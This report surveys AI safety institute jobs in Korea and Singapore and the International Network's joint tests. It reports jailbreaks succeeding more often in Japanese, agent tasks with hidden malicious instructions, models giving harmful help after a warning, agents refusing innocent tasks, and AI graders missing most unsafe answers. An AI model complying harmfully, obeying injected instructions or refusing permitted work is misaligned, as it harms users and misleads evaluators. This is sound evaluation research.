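Korea AISI opened in November 2024 with eight people, all on loan from ETRI. The plan was to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. Asia Business Daily reported criticism that this was too few for international cooperation and thorough safety work, and linked the problem to the institute's place inside ETRI. It contrasted Korea AISI with the British institute, which had about 130 staff and reportedly paid up to 200 million won a year.

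The newspaper didn't name the critics, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to an institute on its first day. But 30 people would be a small staff for three sections that cover policy, evaluation and fundamental research. Korea AISI appears not to have published a headcount since, so it is unclear whether it ever reached 30. The AI Basic Act has given the institute a stronger legal basis, but it still sends applicants to ETRI. Candidates can ask at interview how many people work in the section they would join.

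### Singapore

NTU employs the researchers at the Digital Trust Centre. Many of its advertisements describe the centre's work on "trust technologies" without mentioning the AISI, so applicants have to judge from the duties whether a job involves AI safety. NTU has advertised these posts at the centre, several of them in early 2025:

- Research fellow in multimodal model testing. Nanyang Technological University (2025) wanted someone to study models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, make them more robust, and design and run tests of their risks. This is the closest match to the AISI's work.
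- Research fellow in trust technologies. Nanyang Technological University listed assessing the trustworthiness of AI models among many possible topics, alongside quantum trust and computing on private data.
- Research engineer. Nanyang Technological University's *Research Engineer I (Trust Technologies)* is a job turning research into working prototypes, with AI safety as one of four areas. A second post with the same title, Nanyang Technological University's *Research Engineer I (Trust Technologies)*, involves working with industry, mainly on machine learning that protects private data.
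- Principal research engineer. Nanyang Technological University's *Principal Research Engineer (Trust Technologies)* is the most senior of these posts. It covers AI safety, digital identity and privacy.

A higher-grade job does not necessarily involve more safety work. Nanyang Technological University's *Research Engineer II (Trust Technologies)* covers privacy, security and blockchain, and does not mention AI safety.

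In Singapore, "research fellow" is the usual title for a postdoctoral researcher, so these posts normally require a PhD. Research engineers more often have a bachelor's or master's degree. The copy of Nanyang Technological University's model-testing advertisement on the job board jobRxiv gives no salary or contract length, and it sends applicants to the university's own recruitment site. The centre depends on a grant that began in October 2022, so most of its contracts are probably for a fixed term. Candidates may want to ask how long the post's funding will last.

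A job at AI Singapore, a national research programme that Nanyang Technological University (NTU) also hosts, gives a rough idea of pay at the AISI. The job site NodeFlair estimates that the role, advertised in NTU's *AI Engineer (Safety)* listing, pays S$4,316 to S$8,383 a month. This range is NodeFlair's own estimate, not NTU's offer.

People without a PhD can also join the Digital Trust Centre as students. The centre has supported doctoral students at NTU, some with scholarships that run from 2022 to 2026.

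#### IMDA and other universities

IMDA and NTU are separate employers with separate applications. IMDA would suit someone who wants to help decide what the government does with test results, and it probably gives publications less weight than a university does.

Other universities hire people with the centre's money. National University of Singapore's *Research Assistant (Centre for Trusted Internet and Community)* (2025) was a post on a Digital Trust Centre project about the trustworthiness of AI agents. It required a bachelor's degree (the university preferred a master's), programming skills and a strong background in machine learning. The work is close to the AISI's interest in agents, but the employer is the university. A job board labels the post "permanent", which is worth checking because research assistants usually work on projects with limited funding.

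#### Work passes

Foreign professionals usually need an Employment Pass to work in Singapore, and the employer applies for it through the Ministry of Manpower. The salary must reach a minimum that rises with the applicant's age, and most applicants must also pass a points test based partly on their qualifications and the employer's workforce. The minimum salary is more likely to be a problem for a junior research engineer than for a research fellow.

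NTU mentions no nationality limit in the jobRxiv copies of its two research fellow advertisements. IMDA may be stricter for jobs that involve sensitive government information, so foreigners may want to ask before applying.

### How a new PhD would apply

Suppose someone has just finished a PhD and has two recent conference papers on evaluating language models, one as first author and one as second author.

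A candidate for Korea AISI first checks whether the conference that accepted their first-authored paper is on ETRI's approved list. If it is, that paper alone makes them eligible. Their second paper can't, because they were neither its first nor its corresponding author. An eligible candidate then waits for a recruitment round, looks for an evaluation post in Pangyo, and writes the application in Korean, hiding their university's name if the notice requires it. The process is likely to take three or four months.

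In Singapore, the same person would apply on NTU's recruitment site for a research fellow post in model testing when one is open. The application should explain how the two papers relate to the tests NTU wants to build. NTU does not appear to have a fixed publication rule like ETRI's, so the second-authored paper could help. Before accepting an offer, the candidate should ask whether the post is part of the AISI's work, because another project at the centre might involve no safety testing.

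## Joint testing and technical diplomacy

The four institutes work with foreign counterparts through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members planned to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to include countries at every level of development. They would share test results "as appropriate", which left each government free to withhold its own.

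In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change seems to have attracted little public criticism, though Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described it as part of a wider trend. The US institute had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier.

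The Network may have changed more than its name. Its first guidance, from July 2026, is largely about measuring what models can do, and leaves out red teaming and tests of how models tend to behave. But the Network had concentrated on testing methods from the start, so the new name is also a fair description of its work.

### Three joint tests

| Exercise | Subject | Led by | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
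| Pilot, October–November 2024 | How settings affect scores on public benchmarks | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Second, first results February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 |
| Third, July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks and fraud; cybersecurity | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) | Two in each strand, not named |

Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the scores are now history. The lessons about method have lasted better.

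The pilot showed why institutes need to compare methods. Three teams gave the same model the same school maths problems, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams met weekly, shared code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way their software extracted the final answer. After the fix, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

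### The language test, step by step

The second exercise shows most clearly what staff do. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process and includes sections by the institutes that graded each language.

**Choosing risks and models.** The institutes picked five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations and jailbreaks. They tested two models with downloadable weights, which they could run without special access from a developer. A third model graded the answers, chosen from a different family to reduce bias.

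The English set had 699 prompts from three existing datasets. One was AnswerCarefully, from Japan's NII. The Cabinet Office was probably referring to this dataset when it complained that J-AISI was passing on other people's work. The members then used both people and software to produce more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Native speakers checked the translations.

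The Canadian CAISI handled Cantonese and Farsi, and translated only part of the prompt set for each. Its Cantonese prompts needed heavy editing because the translation software kept confusing the language with Mandarin. Some prompts also had problems that better translation could not fix. One concerned copyright in T.S. Eliot's work, which expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so there would be nothing wrong with a model helping a Canadian user copy "The Waste Land".

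Singapore AISI tried out different settings, such as the randomness of the models' answers and the limit on their length, and refined the instructions for the AI grader. It then loaded everything into Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, and ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own set-ups to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Repeat runs in English and Japanese looked consistent, but the published scores come from a single run per language.

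**Grading.** Singapore wrote a guide for the human graders, and each institute graded one to three languages. For a language with the full set of prompts, two models produced 1,398 answers. The graders recorded whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and explained any disagreement with the AI grader. Some answers were gibberish or off topic, so the institutes agreed to add a "not applicable" label partway through. Korea AISI's reviewers often disagreed with each other, and one reversed a judgement on a second reading. They suggested replacing yes-or-no grades with a scale.

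**Comparing and publishing.** Singapore analysed the overall patterns, while the other institutes wrote up the results for their own languages. The first summary, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), came out in February and lists the UK as a third lead. The full report followed in June.

Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and the gap with English there could be large. In J-AISI's own run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, English answers were worse than those in several other languages.

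#### How far the AI grader agreed with people

The AI grader and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the most common type of disagreement, the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

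These rates are hard to interpret because they mix disagreement about whether an answer was acceptable with disagreement about whether it counted as a refusal, which matters much less for safety. In French, the AI grader and people agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases, and most of their disagreement was about refusals.

J-AISI's figures show a more serious problem. When most answers are safe, an AI grader can agree with human graders almost all the time and still miss most of the unacceptable answers. On 400 prompts in Japanese, J-AISI's human graders found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, of which the AI grader caught 41. They found 30 from the other model, of which it caught 11. For the second model, the human and AI graders disagreed about acceptability on only 19 of the 400 answers, or less than 5%, but those 19 were nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable ones.

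Across both models, the AI grader missed 59 of the 111 unsafe answers. The Japanese team thought it showed promise as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that people had accepted. That seems generous, since the main purpose of screening is to catch unsafe answers.

Even these figures may make the AI grader look more reliable than it is. The Japanese team's human graders could see its verdicts while they worked, which may have swayed them. J-AISI recommended hiding the verdicts in future.

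### Testing agents

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both strands of the exercise.

In the strand on leaks and fraud, each of two agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful. Others were innocent but exposed the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, or required it to notice a risk, such as a password in a file it had to publish. The tools were simulated so that a mistake could not hurt anyone. Staff had to translate about 1,000 of these tools and about 1,200 tasks and keep the two consistent, because a tool could fail if a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool.

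One agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%, well below the scores in the language exercise. An agent could fail by refusing an innocent task or being unable to use a tool, as well as by acting unsafely, so the lower scores can't be put down to agents being less safe alone. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian team found that agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they struggled with the translated tools. One model scored better on sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. Future tests therefore need to record whether an agent refused a harmful task or was unable to complete it.

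This time Singapore used two AI graders and, as Japan had suggested, kept their verdicts off the main grading sheet. One grader's verdicts differed from the human graders' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The models, tasks and languages had changed since the previous exercise, so it isn't clear how much of the increase in disagreement came from hiding the verdicts.

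Other institutes ran their own variations. Korea AISI varied the randomness of one agent's output and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with one exception on fraud that it could not explain. France rewrote the instructions for the AI graders, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.

The UK led the cybersecurity strand. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, while Canada, Korea and Kenya helped to analyse the results. The most useful lessons were about wasted effort and faulty tests:

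- Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.
- Between 13% and 40% of failed attempts on one benchmark, depending on the model, showed signs of a fault in the test environment. In one task the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

The institutes found the wrong file name by reading transcripts, which is slow work, and would otherwise have blamed the model. The report also needed a closer check, because Seah and colleagues found in the results that more randomness hurt the performance of "Model E" but attribute the effect to "Model F" in their summary.

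### From tests to shared guidance

The Network's diplomacy is mostly technical writing. In San Diego, members held workshops with researchers and companies on what makes a good evaluation. UK AISI published the result in February 2026 as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points of agreement and five open questions.

The points of agreement are fairly basic. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, explain their methods, check the quality of their results and report uncertainty. They should also consider different languages and cultures. The exercises that Singapore and Japan led probably contributed to this last point.

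When members disagree, they publish the issue as an open question, as they did when they could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. This lets ten governments produce a joint document quickly, but it keeps the harder issues out of the agreed part. The Network does not appear to have published any voting procedure.

Some members have more influence than others. The US CAISI hosted the San Diego talks, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's existing work, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. NIST also says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. An official from a smaller institute negotiating a technical definition may therefore be dealing with a colleague with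 a political brief.

#### The July 2026 guidance

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, as they completed their first best-practice document. It covers tests that software can grade and is for third-party evaluators, who test models for businesses and governments.

*Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes through the work in order, from setting objectives to finding bugs. One of its most practical recommendations is to split the test questions into three separate groups. Evaluators often adjust prompts to get the best performance from a model, and if they do so on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. With 100 questions, an evaluator might explore with 3, tune the prompts on 75 and keep 22 for the final test.

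The Network also tells evaluators to check AI graders against human judgement on a representative sample, and the Japanese results support this advice. J-AISI's experience suggests that the sample should include many unsafe answers, because overall agreement can hide the most important errors.

The guidance shows Singapore's influence. It recommends Moonshot alongside Inspect, the UK institute's toolkit, and repeatedly refers readers to a testing guide from Singapore's IMDA. A small institute can shape an international text by having a usable tool or document ready when drafting starts.

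#### The Canadian and Singaporean papers

Individual members took up some of the questions left open in February, and published their answers alongside the guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers from Canada, Singapore and France. Each institute writes for itself, so it can take a position without getting ten governments to agree. The institutes still coordinate, and the Canadian and Singaporean papers both refer readers to the French one.

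The Canadian paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, argues for openness by default. Evaluators should disclose their purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. They should hold back dangerous material, such as working jailbreaks or questions about making weapons, and share it only with those who need it, such as the developer or a government institute. They should also keep some test questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

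In an example from ISED, a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right could plausibly have a true success rate on similar questions anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The Network's three-way split makes the final result less precise, because a test of only 22 questions would have a range about twice as wide. Evaluators with few questions therefore have to choose between tuning their prompts well and measuring the result precisely.

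Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) is about testing the products that companies build on models. A model that does well on a general benchmark may still invent a refund policy when a shop uses it as a customer service chatbot. Singapore AISI recommends testing the whole product under realistic conditions, with the tools and filters that customers would encounter. It also advises evaluators to decide which failures are unacceptable no matter how well the product does overall. It acknowledges that results from such specific tests are hard to compare, which is a problem for a network that wants comparable results.

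#### The Japan–Korea workshop

Members also work in pairs. Singapore and Korea have tested agents together. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026 for about 30 of their researchers and engineers.

On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese side described its trials in areas such as healthcare and robotics. On the second, more technical day, J-AISI explained JAI-Trust, a project to build Japanese safety and security benchmarks, and the Korean side presented its work on red teaming models that handle images or sound as well as text. Both sides discussed testing across languages and cultures, a problem they share because most public benchmarks are first written in English.

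J-AISI, whose secretariat is at IPA, said the workshop aimed to lay the groundwork for regular exchange. It announced no signed agreement or plan for a joint project, so it is too early to tell whether the workshop will lead to anything. Staff presented unfinished methods to people with similar problems and answered their questions.

### Influence without early access

A sceptic could say that all this matters little if an institute can't test the leading models before their release. Once a model is public, the developer has already made the most important decision, which is whether to release it. The language exercise, for example, tested models that anyone could download, and the full report came out months after the tests.

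Britain is in a much stronger position. In October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the UK institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. The institute also had access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which was not public. Even this access looks fragile, because the confirmation followed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the British until US authorities had assessed them.

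J-AISI has signed memoranda of cooperation with two of the same companies, Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and OpenAI on 29 May 2026. Its brief description of the Anthropic memorandum refers to a "trusted AI ecosystem" and does not mention testing models before release. Five months after signing it, J-AISI wrote that Japan still needed to "explore cooperation" with companies on safety assessments. The Anthropic memorandum therefore probably did not give J-AISI anything like Britain's access. It is unclear whether the OpenAI memorandum goes further.

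The sceptic is right about release decisions, because an institute that first sees a model on launch day can't delay the launch. At best, its findings might affect the next version.

But early access would not have solved the problems that the joint tests uncovered. J-AISI needed people who could read Japanese to grade hundreds of answers before it could discover that an AI grader was missing unsafe ones. A team in London testing an unreleased model with an unreliable grader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was safe. Shared methods also help evaluators who will never get early access, including the businesses and agencies that need to test a product before they buy it.

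The practical effect of this is harder to establish. Vij and colleagues offer their findings to developers as feedback, but don't report that either developer changed a model because of them. The best-practice guidance is only a few months old, and its value will depend on whether evaluators outside the Network use it.
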